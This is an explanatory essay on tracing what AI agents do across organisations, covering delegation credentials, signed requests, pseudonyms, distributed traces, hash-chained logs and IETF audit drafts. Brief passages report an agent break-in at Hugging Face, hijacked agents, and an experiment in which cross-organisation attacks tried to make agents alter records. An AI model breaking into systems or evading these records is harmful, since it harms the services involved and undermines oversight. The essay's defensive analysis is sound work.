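A signature identifies the sender of a request but not the person who permitted it. A delegation credential is a signed statement of what a user has allowed an agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and signatures that an outside service can check.

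Suppose the shop's owner signs a credential that lets his agent spend up to $300 at the wholesaler before Friday. The agent presents the credential with its order. The wholesaler checks the owner's signature, confirms that the credential names this agent, and compares the order with the limits. It accepts an order for $240 and refuses one for $3,000. If the wholesaler stores the credential with the order, it can later show that the owner authorised an agent to spend that much.

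The checks still don't cover the owner's purpose. He wanted a single delivery, but the monthly repeat would pass every check if each payment fell within the limits. To rule it out, he would have had to foresee the problem and write "one order only". A hijacked agent could also spend $300 on something useless without breaking any rule. Credentials are also only as reliable as the people who sign them, since an impostor who claims to be the hardware shop's landlord can sign that claim too.

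An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, describes a chain of credentials in which no link may have broader permissions or a later expiry date than the link before it. The owner's assistant, authorized to spend $300 until Friday, could authorize a purchasing agent to spend $200 until Wednesday, but could not grant it $400 or an extra week. The wholesaler checks every link and rejects the chain if any link breaks the rule. If it saw only the last link, it could not tell whether the assistant had passed on more authority than it had.

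### The schemes of autumn 2026

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Today, a personal agent often signs in as the customer and clicks through pages built for people, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. Under Poppy, the agent identifies itself as an agent. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that the agent can start as a guest, which may be enough to check whether a product is in stock. If a task needs an account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read the account or also make changes.

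This would help the wholesaler a lot, because it could distinguish the agent's order from the address change the owner made himself an hour later. But permission to make changes is broad, and might cover the order, the delivery address and the monthly repeat together. The partners list more detailed permissions as a possible addition. A Poppy session also connects an agent's actions within one company, including those before and after sign-in, but doesn't by itself connect the paint order to a job on a marketplace.

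In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, began Trusted Agent Delegation, a different project. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem as intermediaries hiding users from websites. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. When a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The project would let a website ask for one of four levels of identification, depending on the risk.

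| Level | What the website receives about the user | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Judge only the agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between the requests in one session and one instance of the agent | Stop that session without affecting other users |
| Account | A stable identifier from the agent's operator or a third party | Recognise the same user in later sessions |
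| Unique | An identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise the same person on any website |

Only the unique level reliably links actions on different platforms, and it does so by identifying the person rather than the agent. If three agents from three providers all worked for the same user, it would connect them, which no single provider's records can do. But it would not show which agent had ordered the paint.

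Websites would also report abusive users to the company that operates the agent, which would have to act on the reports, much as email companies act on spam complaints. Cloudflare plans to ask for evidence of this before it lists an operator as verified. Giving the operator this job makes sense because it can usually find a user more easily than a website can, but the website would have to trust the operator to investigate its own paying customer.

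Both projects are at an early stage. Meta's Muse has used Poppy in a live demonstration to get a mortgage preapproval letter for an executive of the lender Rocket, but the partners had not yet published a first specification when they announced the protocol. Trusted Agent Delegation plans to take its proposals to the IETF but has given no dates. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the members of its coalition are unnamed. The companies also have commercial interests in the projects. Cloudflare earns money by controlling access to websites, and Tools for Humanity would benefit if more websites asked for World ID.

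### Who uses identifiers, and who blocks agents

Some large companies already sign requests, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and is growing by about 50 a week. But the directory includes bots of every kind, and its size doesn't show what share of agents' actions is signed.

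PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI. OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined the Poppy protocol as design partners, but they do not necessarily use it yet.

The law mostly requires something simpler than an identifier. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that someone told this may still not know which system it is. Such a notice would not have led Demir, the student who spotted the harmful code change, to AISI.

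Many websites block agents entirely. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, cited Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase as examples, according to Biometric Update. Walmart and Shopify have chosen to work with agents and are partners in Poppy.

A shop has good reasons to block agents. It earns nothing from advertisements that no person sees, and it bears most of the cost when a customer disputes a purchase. In a survey by the fraud prevention firm SEON, 65% of American adults said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud, but the shop usually pays.

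A ban works best against agents that identify themselves. Suppose a website accepts a share *a* of requests from agents that declare themselves, and detects and blocks a share *d* of requests from agents that don't. Undeclared agents get a share 1 − *d* of their requests through, so declaring itself improves an agent's access only if *a* is greater than 1 − *d*. If the website bans all declared agents and blocks 60% of undeclared requests, undeclared agents still get 40% of their requests through. At that detection rate, the website would have to accept more than 40% of declared requests for declaring to improve an agent's access.

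A person whose honest agent can't buy a train ticket may switch to one that can. Bryan Becker, who leads the project at Cloudflare, warned that if well-behaved agents don't get more access, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules". He has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound wherever websites have trouble detecting agents.

A ban can also make incidents harder to trace. An agent that would have identified itself with a signature may instead use the user's own login, so the shop records an ordinary customer. If the agent then makes a mistake, the shop has no reason to contact the agent's provider.

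The calculation leaves out the consequences of being caught. Meta could not easily disguise Muse's traffic, and it has a reputation and business partners to protect. A small company or a person running an agent at home has less to lose. A complete ban is therefore likely to exclude the companies that are easiest to hold responsible and miss some agents whose operators are hardest to find. Websites could reduce this effect by letting declared agents read most pages and asking for stronger identification before a payment. Cloudflare already lets its customers set different rules for different pages.

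### Where the link breaks

The operator of a cloud agent can sign the agent's requests because they pass through computers the operator controls. An agent in the user's own browser sends requests from the user's computer, often under the user's login, so a website may be unable to tell the agent from the user. The agent's software could sign its requests on that computer, but 1Password, which makes password managers, points out that a website can't be sure which program on an ordinary laptop sent a request, and that other programs running under the same user can read the agent's keys from memory. If the agent uses a provider's model, the provider could issue each run a new key that expires within minutes. A thief would then have little time to use a stolen key, though another program on the laptop might still use it during the run. Cloudflare's delegation paper deals mainly with agents hosted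 off the user's machine and treats local agents separately.

When users run an open model themselves, there may be no provider to sign its requests. The user can buy a web address, publish a key there and sign requests, but can also abandon the address after causing trouble and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest software that wants recognition. A website can require a credential from somebody it trusts, such as a bank that has checked the user's identity. That would restore the link to a person on that website, but it would also turn away harmless users who have no such credential. Chan and colleagues recommend that services stay open to AI systems without IDs, although a payment service might limit how often such systems can use it.

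Keys can also leak, as access tokens do. Anyone who copies a provider's private key can produce valid signatures, so websites would attribute the thief's requests to the provider. The provider can publish a new key and withdraw the stolen one without losing its identity, because websites recognise it by its directory's address. But the provider first has to notice the theft, and websites may go on accepting the old key until they check the directory again.

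An agent that breaks into a website has no reason to sign its requests, so signatures would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had added them at a point in its network that every outgoing request had to pass through and that the agents could not change. Even then, an agent that reached a computer outside OpenAI's network could have sent unsigned requests from there. The method is better suited to tracing mistakes, such as the unwanted paint orders, by agents that stay within their systems.

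A signature for a whole service doesn't distinguish between the people who use the same agent. Trusted Agent Delegation addresses this with its session and account levels. Cloudflare also has a tool in early access that uses a coded version of the user's identifier to let a website restrict one account behind an agent without blocking the agent's other users. These identifiers may not distinguish between runs by the same user, so the website should still record the time of each action.

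The link is weakest when a person passes the task on. The request that posts the shopfront job can carry a signature, a run number and a chain of credentials. But the worker then calls the owner from her own phone, so he sees none of these identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls it. This could work when the agent makes the call, but not when a hired worker does.

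The marketplace could ask workers to give the owner a job number when they call. He could quote it in a complaint, and the marketplace could use it to find the customer's account. A marketplace label such as RentAHuman's "human" would add little, because customers choose it themselves. But a worker who pretends to be from the city council will not mention a job number, and an honest worker may leave it out because it sounds odd or because she has asked her brother to make the call.

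Written messages can lose their identifiers too. If the owner copies an agent's email into a group chat, the email's hidden information is not copied with it. A visible line such as "Sent by an AI agent, reference 4417" is more likely to survive, unless someone trims the message.

### An identifier also follows the user

An identifier that links an agent's actions on different websites also links its user's actions. Flanagan describes a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs little of this information, but if the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site all receive the same identifier, anyone who combines their records can learn about the medical condition and the job search. An agent's records can reveal more than ordinary browsing does because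 they may include what the user was trying to achieve.

Mozilla's *The web should remain anonymous by default* compares the web to a street where people can walk around without a name tag. It warns that growing bot traffic is pushing websites to make every visitor log in. Identifiers designed for agents could therefore end up applying to people too.

Cloudflare summarizes the difficulty as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". On a web that anyone can join anonymously, a blocked user can return under a new name. If websites require a known identity, they can hold users responsible, but those users are no longer anonymous. Keeping both anonymity and accountability probably requires somebody to make and enforce rules, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that provides both for website visitors. The slogan is a rule of thumb, but it describes the available schemes fairly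 well.

One reply is to give an agent a different pseudonym on each website. A provider could compute it as *p* = *H*(*k*, *u*, *s*), where *u* is the user's account number, *s* is the website's name and *k* is a secret key that only the provider has. *H* is a keyed hash function, which turns these inputs into a random-looking code that nobody can reproduce without *k*. The owner's agent would have the same code on every visit to the wholesaler and an unrelated code at the marketplace. The two sites could not link the agent's visits by comparing codes, but the provider could, because it can compute both.

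| What the provider puts into the code | Can one website link two visits? | Can two websites link their records? | What can the provider find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | Yes | Yes | The user |
| User and website | Yes | No | The user |
| Run and website | Only within one run | No | The run |

For the paint order, pseudonyms work as well as a universal identifier. The wholesaler sends the provider the code and the time of the order. The provider recomputes the code for each of its users until one matches and then looks for a run at that time. The wholesaler learns nothing about the owner's dealings with anyone else.

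Pseudonyms work less well against a person who spreads a harmful plan over several websites. Suppose a burglar's agent splits its innocent-looking requests about a shop among three marketplaces. If the agent carried a universal identifier, the marketplaces could compare records and see that one user had made all three requests, but with pseudonyms the codes would not match. The provider could still find the pattern if the burglar used one account, but only if a marketplace were suspicious enough to ask. If the burglar used three providers, nobody could find the pattern from the codes alone.

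Pseudonyms also leave the provider in control of tracing. If it has deleted the key, has gone out of business or refuses to cooperate, the code identifies no one. If it has deleted only the transcript, the code may identify an account but not the request that started the run. And a provider that can trace every code holds a detailed record of its users' lives, which a court might demand or a thief might steal.

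Pseudonyms also offer only limited privacy. An agent that buys something normally has to give a name, a delivery address and payment details. If the wholesaler and the marketplace both have the owner's email address, they can link his accounts without the codes. Pseudonyms are therefore more useful for browsing and asking questions than for buying.

Anonymous credentials protect privacy more strongly but allow less tracing. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent first registers with an organisation that checks whether it meets certain conditions, such as belonging to a registered company. The agent can then prove to a website that it has passed the check without revealing which registered agent it is, and it receives a credential for a limited number of requests. A code based on the website's name and the current period prevents the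 agent from using the same registration to get a second credential there during that period.

The website can use this to limit heavy traffic from a single agent, but not to recognise a returning agent, block one that misbehaved, or check afterwards which agent did what. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some misuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, would be harder to detect. An agent might also register several times if registration is cheap. A website could still recognise some visitors by their network addresses, but this would weaken the anonymity the system is meant to provide.

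Browser makers are helping to develop a related system called Private Access Control Tokens. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, a website that knows a user well could issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser would show to other websites as proof that a human is involved. A shop could accept such a token before it lets an agent look at prices. If the agent then ordered the wrong paint, the anonymous token would not help the shop find the run that placed the order.

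How much an agent has to identify itself should depend on what it is about to do. An agent that reads opening hours can reasonably remain anonymous, while one that places an order or changes a setting could carry a pseudonym that its provider can trace. Chan and colleagues similarly would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure. But somebody has to decide who may ask the provider to trace a pseudonym. A court could order a trace after a serious crime, but a shopkeeper left with $240 worth of unwanted paint would probably have to rely on the provider's complaints department.

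## Can records held by different organisations be joined into one trace?

A wholesaler can use a signature or a pseudonym to find out which provider to ask about a single order. But an order may be one step in a job that passes through several companies, each with a record of only its own part. When all the programs belong to one company, engineers already join such records using a method called distributed tracing.

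### How a trace works

One click on a shopping site can set off requests to dozens of programs. To find which one failed, engineers give the click a trace identifier, a number that each program writes in its log and passes on with its next request. Each step also has its own number and a pointer to the step before it.

The same method could work for the shopfront errand. Suppose the marketplace uses a separate text-message company to alert workers who live near the shop. The agent's software picks the trace identifier 7F3A and sends it to the marketplace with the job, and the marketplace passes it to the text-message company.

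| Trace | Step | Previous step | Who has the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7F3A | 1 | None | Provider | The directory company asked whether the shop was trading |
| 7F3A | 2 | 1 | Provider | The agent sent the job to the marketplace |
| 7F3A | 3 | 2 | Marketplace | The marketplace published the job |
| 7F3A | 4 | 3 | Text-message company | An alert went to the worker |

An investigator who collects every record marked 7F3A can order them by following the pointers, even if the companies' clocks don't match. Real identifiers are much longer, so two systems are very unlikely to generate the same one.

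If the marketplace has deleted its record, the text-message company's record still carries 7F3A and refers to step 3, so the investigator can tell that something is missing and roughly where. If the marketplace never passed the number on, the text-message company's alert has no visible connection to the errand, and a search for 7F3A won't find it.

Joining the records through a shared trace identifier could have revealed the unwanted monthly paint order a month before the second delivery arrived. A program could have compared the owner's request with the wholesaler's repeating order on the day the agent placed it.

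### Where the trace ends

The worker taps the alert, and the marketplace's app records step 5 when she opens the job. She finds the shop door locked, switches to her phone's keypad and dials the owner's number. The trace ends there, because the app and the keypad don't share information about the job or the call, and an ordinary phone call has no place to put 7F3A. The phone company records the call as a new event with no link to the earlier steps.

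The agent can extend the trace to an email by putting the number 7F3A in a hidden header, which the owner's mail service stores with the message. But when the owner forwards the email to his nephew, the owner's mail program usually creates a new message with new headers and copies only the visible text. The forwarded email then lacks the number, so the trace doesn't include what the nephew does next.

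A trace can also resume after a gap, which makes the gap easy to miss. When the worker uploads her photograph, the marketplace records step 6 and points it to step 5. Every pointer now leads to a record, so software that looks for missing steps finds none. The phone call does not appear in the trace, which is the same whether or not she told the owner she was calling from the city council.

The marketplace could bring the call into the trace by having workers phone through its app, as some taxi apps do to hide drivers' and passengers' numbers from each other. It would then have the time and length of the call, but not the words unless it recorded the conversation, which in many places requires consent. A worker in a hurry could still use her own phone.

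### What the IETF draft would add

Ordinary tracing shows which program called which, but not who wanted the work done or who permitted it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes adding this information and passing it between organisations. The paper is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it.

Each party would record its own part in the job and label its records with the same trace identifier. The paper proposes four types of record and illustrates them with an agent that manages a calendar.

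| Type of record | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | The user's request to the agent |
| Action | A request that took effect at a tool or outside service | At 10:00, the agent creates a calendar event |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another | At 10:01, the agent lets a second agent send email until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what the agent may do | At 10:02, the user adds permission to write to the calendar |

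If these records are treated as one run, they show the agent writing to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably didn't mean the samples to fit together so closely. But an auditor would look for this kind of problem, and could find it only by comparing the action record with the authorisation record.

In the paper's example of a dispute, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake. The joined records would show where "cheap" was dropped from the request.

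An agent's own log is weak evidence in such a dispute, so the outside service would record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported. Two further kinds of evidence would make the records harder to fake. Attestation is signed evidence of where a record came from, and can include which software was running and its configuration. A transparency receipt is a signed confirmation from an independent log that it has registered a particular record. Anyone with the receipt can later prove that the record existed and has not changed since.

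If the owner disputes the paint order, attestation could show that the record came from the wholesaler's real ordering system, and a receipt could show that the wholesaler did not change it after the owner complained. The record could pass both checks and still be wrong, for instance because a clerk packed cream paint and typed "white".

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The design is meant for investigations after the event. It may be possible to use the same records to stop an agent while it works, but their design does not cover it.

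### The proposed AUDIT group

Companies can join their records only if they agree on a format. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a Birds-of-a-Feather (BoF) session to discuss forming a working group that would define one (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). A BoF held for this purpose is meant to find out whether there is enough agreement and energy, and a narrow enough task, to justify creating the group.

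The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the public history of the request contains no reason. The topic returned in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda gave the AUDIT session 90 minutes, including half an hour of open discussion about what the group should do, and barred presentations of finished solutions. On December 1, Flanagan listed the session among the places where participants discussed agents' identity. It is unclear whether the session won enough support for a working group. If it did, the group would still have to write the standards and persuade companies to use them.

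In May, Kieran Sweeney, who is building a product that lets people delegate their logins to agents, raised a practical objection to the draft charter. The proposal relies heavily on OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account, and could carry the trace identifier inside an OAuth token. But a consumer's agent may visit many shops that use only a login cookie or an API key, so Sweeney asked for a receipt that would work at those shops too. The architecture also allows the identifier to travel in a web request's headers, but a shop that ignores the header will not record it.

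A company may also receive a request from an agent belonging to an organisation it has never dealt with. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF draft, notes that the two organisations generally have no prior agreement covering the interaction. So they have not settled who must keep records, for how long, or who may ask to see them. A shared format would make the records readable, but the organisations would still have to agree on these terms.

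The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. NIST's cybersecurity centre received about 650 responses to a concept paper on agents' identity, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to write new ones. NIST is first working out how to tell agents from people and how to establish that someone has delegated a task.

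### Why an edit shows and an omission does not

A joined trace is useful in a dispute only if nobody has altered its parts. A hash-chained log makes alterations visible. The log's software computes a short code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, so each code also depends on every earlier entry.

In a toy version, a log contains payments of $24, $15 and $60. Each payment's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the payment and dividing by 101. For the first payment, the previous code is set to 0.

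| Entry | Original payment | Original code | Payment after an edit | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 | 24 | $20 | 20 |
| 2 | $15 | 82 | $15 | 54 |
| 3 | $60 | 28 | $60 | 34 |

If someone changes the first payment to $20 but leaves the codes alone, anyone can find the mismatch by redoing the sums. If they also recalculate all the codes, the log is consistent again, but its last code is now 34, so anyone who noted the original 28 can tell that the log has changed. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same code. They usually sign the entries too, so an outsider can't recalculate the chain without the signing key.

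Now suppose the $15 payment took place but nobody logged it. The log contains $24 and $60, with codes 24 and 26, and every check succeeds because the chain protects only the entries in the log. Finding the missing payment requires a record from somewhere else, such as the bank's.

Deleting the latest entries is also hard to detect from the log alone. If someone removes the $60 payment, the remaining log ends at 82 and looks as if it never had a third entry. A transparency receipt solves this if an outside party regularly registers the number of entries and the last code. The wholesaler then couldn't delete entries covered by the latest receipt without contradicting it.

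Joined logs can therefore expose some omissions that a single log can't. If the wholesaler has an order marked 7F3A and the provider has no matching tool call, one of them has lost or withheld something. The only second record of the worker's call to the owner is the phone company's, which shows just that two numbers were connected.

### A test with simulated organisations

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a system that combines a hash-chained log with checks on agents from other organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. When a request arrives, the software checks the requesting agent's signature and certificate, and confirms that the answering agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions. It then applies fixed rules to every tool call and logs the calls it allows.

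The test federation had eight simulated organisations, but the security experiments used only two. The researchers tried 14 attacks on five older or small models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. In one attack, the first organisation told the second to mark a student as graduated in the second's own records. The software or the model stopped 43% of all attacks without the extra checks and 84% with them. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

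The researchers inferred some of these figures from how the software works, because for three attacks they ran only the baseline and the decisive check. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five models that judged the results were also being tested, but they nearly always agreed with the other judges.

Most of this improvement comes from blocking bad requests, and the evidence about logs is thinner. In a short test, the log revealed every change to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or details, but not the deletion of entries from the end. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that anyone with an organisation's signing key could create a false history. The eight organisations ran inside one program and wrote to one shared log. The experiment therefore shows that a shared log can work, but it did not test whether separate companies could join their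 own logs.

In one attack, an agent gathers private data about a student from two offices to build a profile. Blocking every request that reads from two offices would also block honest work, so the log flags such requests for a person to review. It flagged one of the harmless test tasks because that task also read from two offices. The reviewer would need to know why someone wanted the data, which the log does not record.

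Exchanging keys in pairs would also become impractical on the open web. Eight organisations need 28 exchanges to connect every pair, and a thousand need 499,500. Public directories of keys, like those that websites already use to check signed requests, would avoid most of this work.

### How much of a chain survives

Even a good format works only where people use it. Suppose each party independently passes the trace identifier on with probability *p*. The identifier then survives a chain of *n* hops with probability *p*ⁿ. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

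| Chain | Calculation | Probability that the whole trace survives |
|---|---|---|
| Five hops at 0.8 | 0.8⁵ | 0.33 |
| Four hops at 0.9 and one human hop at 0.1 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Four perfect hops and one human hop at 0.1 | 1⁴ × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Four hops at 0.9 and one human hop at 0.5 | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 0.33 |

For a five-hop trace to survive nine times out of ten, each hop would need to preserve it with a probability of about 0.98. Perfecting all four software hops raises the chance of a complete trace only from 0.07 to 0.10, because the worker still usually drops the job number. Getting half of workers to pass it on, with the software hops unchanged, raises the chance to 0.33. For errands that involve people, a visible job number and an app that places calls may therefore help more than a better standard between companies.

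Assuming that the hops succeed or fail independently is probably too pessimistic for ordinary commerce. Many shops use the same software, so one update could make thousands of them pass the number on. If all five hops always succeeded or failed together, a trace would survive 80% of the time instead of 33%. But someone who wants to avoid detection will choose a route that drops the number, so the survival rate could be high across all jobs and very low among the harmful ones.

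The records must also still exist when someone asks for them. A five-hop trace needs records from six parties. If each party still has its record with probability 0.9, all six do with probability 0.53, and the chance of recovering the whole trace falls from 0.33 to about 0.17.

A broken trace can still be useful. If the trace of the shopfront errand stops at the marketplace, an investigator can ask the marketplace who took the job and then phone her. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records by hand after the July break-in, but nobody will do that for something as small as ten tins of paint.

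### From a trace to responsibility

A complete trace shows the order of events but not how much each party contributed to the harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that records should make that contribution measurable. The paper uses "provenance" to mean a continuous record of how an outcome came about, including what each party did and what it could have foreseen.

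They define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* as

κ(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ],

where *τ*₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Here *p* stands for a party and not for a probability. Suppose the directory company privately told the worker to mention the city council. If the chance that the owner stops answering unknown callers was 0.30 with that message and would have been 0.05 without it, the company's contribution is 0.25. A party bears responsibility only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any share left over goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap and did not.

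The 0.05 is hard to estimate because it describes a run that never happened. A developer can rerun software without a suspect tool and see what changes, but nobody can replay the owner's afternoon to see what would have happened without the phone call. Hu and colleagues accept that κ is a theoretical guide and that investigators can only approximate it.

Hu and colleagues' experiments address a narrower question, whether partial records of agents' runs can be used to predict which runs will fail. Monitors trained on such records from four sets of test tasks did this much better than chance. On simulated websites, an agent that clicked repeatedly without typing had an estimated failure risk of 0.52, compared with 0.09 for one that was going back through pages productively. These results are evidence that records contain early warnings, but they do not establish who is to blame for a failure.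 In their worked example, they attribute a badly aimed search to the developer of the agent's search skill, but the same record would fit an unclear request from the user.

They also call explicit provenance the only viable basis for making responsibility computable. That may be right if "computable" means an exact percentage for each party, but courts regularly assign responsibility from witnesses and incomplete documents. An approximate trace would often be enough for a shop owner to work out which company to ask for his money back.

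### Why companies might refuse

One of the two objections that Hu and colleagues answer is that the cost of detailed records may favour large companies and delay useful products. They reply that distrust holds agents back, so better records would speed up adoption. Surveys of businesses give this some support, but Meta's Muse spread quickly without any common standard for joined records, so consumers don't appear to be waiting for one.

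The computing takes little time. Nguyen and Husain's checks and log entry took about 174 microseconds per request, while a call to a model usually takes seconds. The larger burden is the staff time needed to change old systems, answer requests for records and argue about what they mean. A small wholesaler would bear much of that burden and gain little except in the occasional dispute. Building the feature into the software that small shops already rent would reduce the burden.

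Trade secrets are a stronger reason to refuse. The owner's request may include the highest price he will pay, which he does not want the wholesaler to read. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a trace without any text exposes the size and shape of a job and the parties that took part earlier. A wholesaler that saw five near-identical steps before its own could guess that the agent had asked five competitors for a quote.

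One remedy is for organisations to join records that contain only hashes of messages, and leave the text with whoever wrote it. If the writer later produces the original request, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the record. Hashing protects short messages less well than long ones because they are easier to guess. A competitor who suspects that a hashed field is a price could hash every price up to $1,000 and look for a match, unless the software combined the price with a secret random number before hashing it. A company can also replace the list of earlier parties with a code that only it can interpret. This hides its suppliers, but an investigator must then ask each company in turn to interpret its code.

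Data protection law also limits which records organisations can keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for holding personal data, to collect no more than its purpose requires, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The possibility of a future complaint is a weak reason to keep every conversation indefinitely. The law still allows some records, and a wholesaler already has to keep its invoices for years. A joined trace would need a stated purpose, such as investigating complaints, and a fixed end date. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the law still applies if someone can link the codes to people.

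A trace is harder to reconcile with a provider's promise to retain no data. The provider could give a zero-retention customer a signed record of each run and keep no copy. The customer could then prove what its agent did, but a dishonest customer could destroy the record, and the provider could not replace it. A transparency receipt would still show that the record had existed, which might count against the customer in court, but the provider could register that fact only if the contract allowed it.

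### How long to keep the records

Delayed effects, such as the shop owner's lost orders, may come to light only after a 30-day log has expired. Companies could therefore keep some parts of a record longer than others. A provider might delete the conversation after 30 days but keep the trace identifier, the times, the account, the next party in the chain and a hash of the text for two years. If the owner complained after two months, these details would link the marketplace's job to the directory company's account. They wouldn't show whether the company asked for a polite call or a threatening one, but if the company produced its own copy of the request, the hash would show whether it matches the deleted text.

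When someone complains about a run, the provider could also keep the full record of that run until the complaint is resolved, and delete other records on schedule. This reduces privacy only slightly because it affects few runs, but it helps only people who complain within the first month.

Two years is arbitrary. It might take five years to notice a hiring agent's bias, but only a week to notice a misdirected payment. Regulators could set longer periods for agents that hire, lend or treat patients, and shorter ones for agents that look up opening hours. But the provider would then have to classify each run correctly at the start, when the user may not have said what the results are for.

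### Who may search

Anyone who can read joined records from many companies has considerable power over the people in them. A government, for instance, could find out who organised a protest. The more complete a trace is, the more it helps an investigator and the more harm it can do if misused. Flanagan expects that deciding what information to pass on, and when, will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms that carry it.

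Limited access is the simplest protection. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting trace identifiers so that only chosen auditors can match them. As with pseudonyms, the wholesaler and the marketplace would hold different codes for the same errand, but an auditor with the right key could match them. To prevent one dishonest auditor from browsing, the system could split the key between two organisations and record every search in a hash-chained log. The log works only if the decryption software can't run without recording the search.

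In a data trust, independent trustees control access to other people's data and have a legal duty to follow agreed purposes. Trustees for agent records might include representatives of providers, shops and the public, and they could refuse a police request that was too broad. They would need to store only an index of which company had which trace, not the records themselves, although a thief could learn a lot even from the index. Somebody would also have to pay the trustees, and if the providers did, shop owners might reasonably doubt the trustees' independence.

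With search on request, every company keeps its own records and there is no index. Suppose the hardware shop's owner has a job number from the worker. A complaints body checks that his case is genuine and sends the number to the marketplace. The marketplace returns the records for that job and names the provider, and the complaints body then sends the provider the same request. Nobody receives records about other errands. The process is slow and can stop if a single company refuses or has gone out of business, but it creates no central collection that someone could misuse.

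Searching by trace identifier is of little use for investigating diffuse effects. The two hundred companies that each sent a worker to phone the hardware shop started two hundred separate traces, and no pointer connects them. An investigator would have to search for the shop instead. Each provider could count its own jobs that mention the shop's phone number and report only the total. If three providers reported 80, 70 and 50, the investigator would know that the shop had a problem without reading any of the requests. The providers would have to agree to count, and somebody would first have to tell them which shop to look for.

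## Can the people and platforms affected report what the record misses?

Providers could count how often their agents send someone to phone the hardware shop, but only after somebody tells them the shop has a problem. The owner knows about it, and the marketplace might too if workers mentioned that he was angry. An investigation can start from an effect such as an annoyed shopkeeper or an unwanted delivery and work back to the agent.

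Chan and colleagues argue for such reports because an agent's provider may not see the agent's later effects. If one provider's agent passes a malicious instruction to another provider's agent, the first provider doesn't see what the second agent does with it. Chan and colleagues propose tools for filing reports, filters that pick out the informative ones, and ways to analyse and answer large numbers of them. People, businesses and other agents could all file reports. When somebody runs an agent on their own computer, no provider monitors it, so reports from those who deal with the agent may be the main outside evidence of what it does.

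### A receipt and a contact route

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) proposes that a service send a receipt for each consequential action an agent takes to the person who sent the agent, so that person can stop or challenge the action. For the paint order, the wholesaler might have emailed the owner, "Ten tins, white, repeats monthly. Cancel here." If he had read the email, he would have found the mistake that day instead of a month later. If his agent also sorts his mail, a text to his phone would be safer. The wholesaler can send receipts to all its customers, so this works even when an agent doesn't identify itself.

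A receipt for the agent's user doesn't help outsiders, such as the shop owner the worker calls. An outsider's receipt would need to include a notice that an AI agent was involved, a contact, a reference number, and how long the records will be kept. It could leave out the user's name. An agent can put this information at the bottom of an email, but when a worker visits or calls, the shop owner gets it only if the worker passes it on, as she would a job number.

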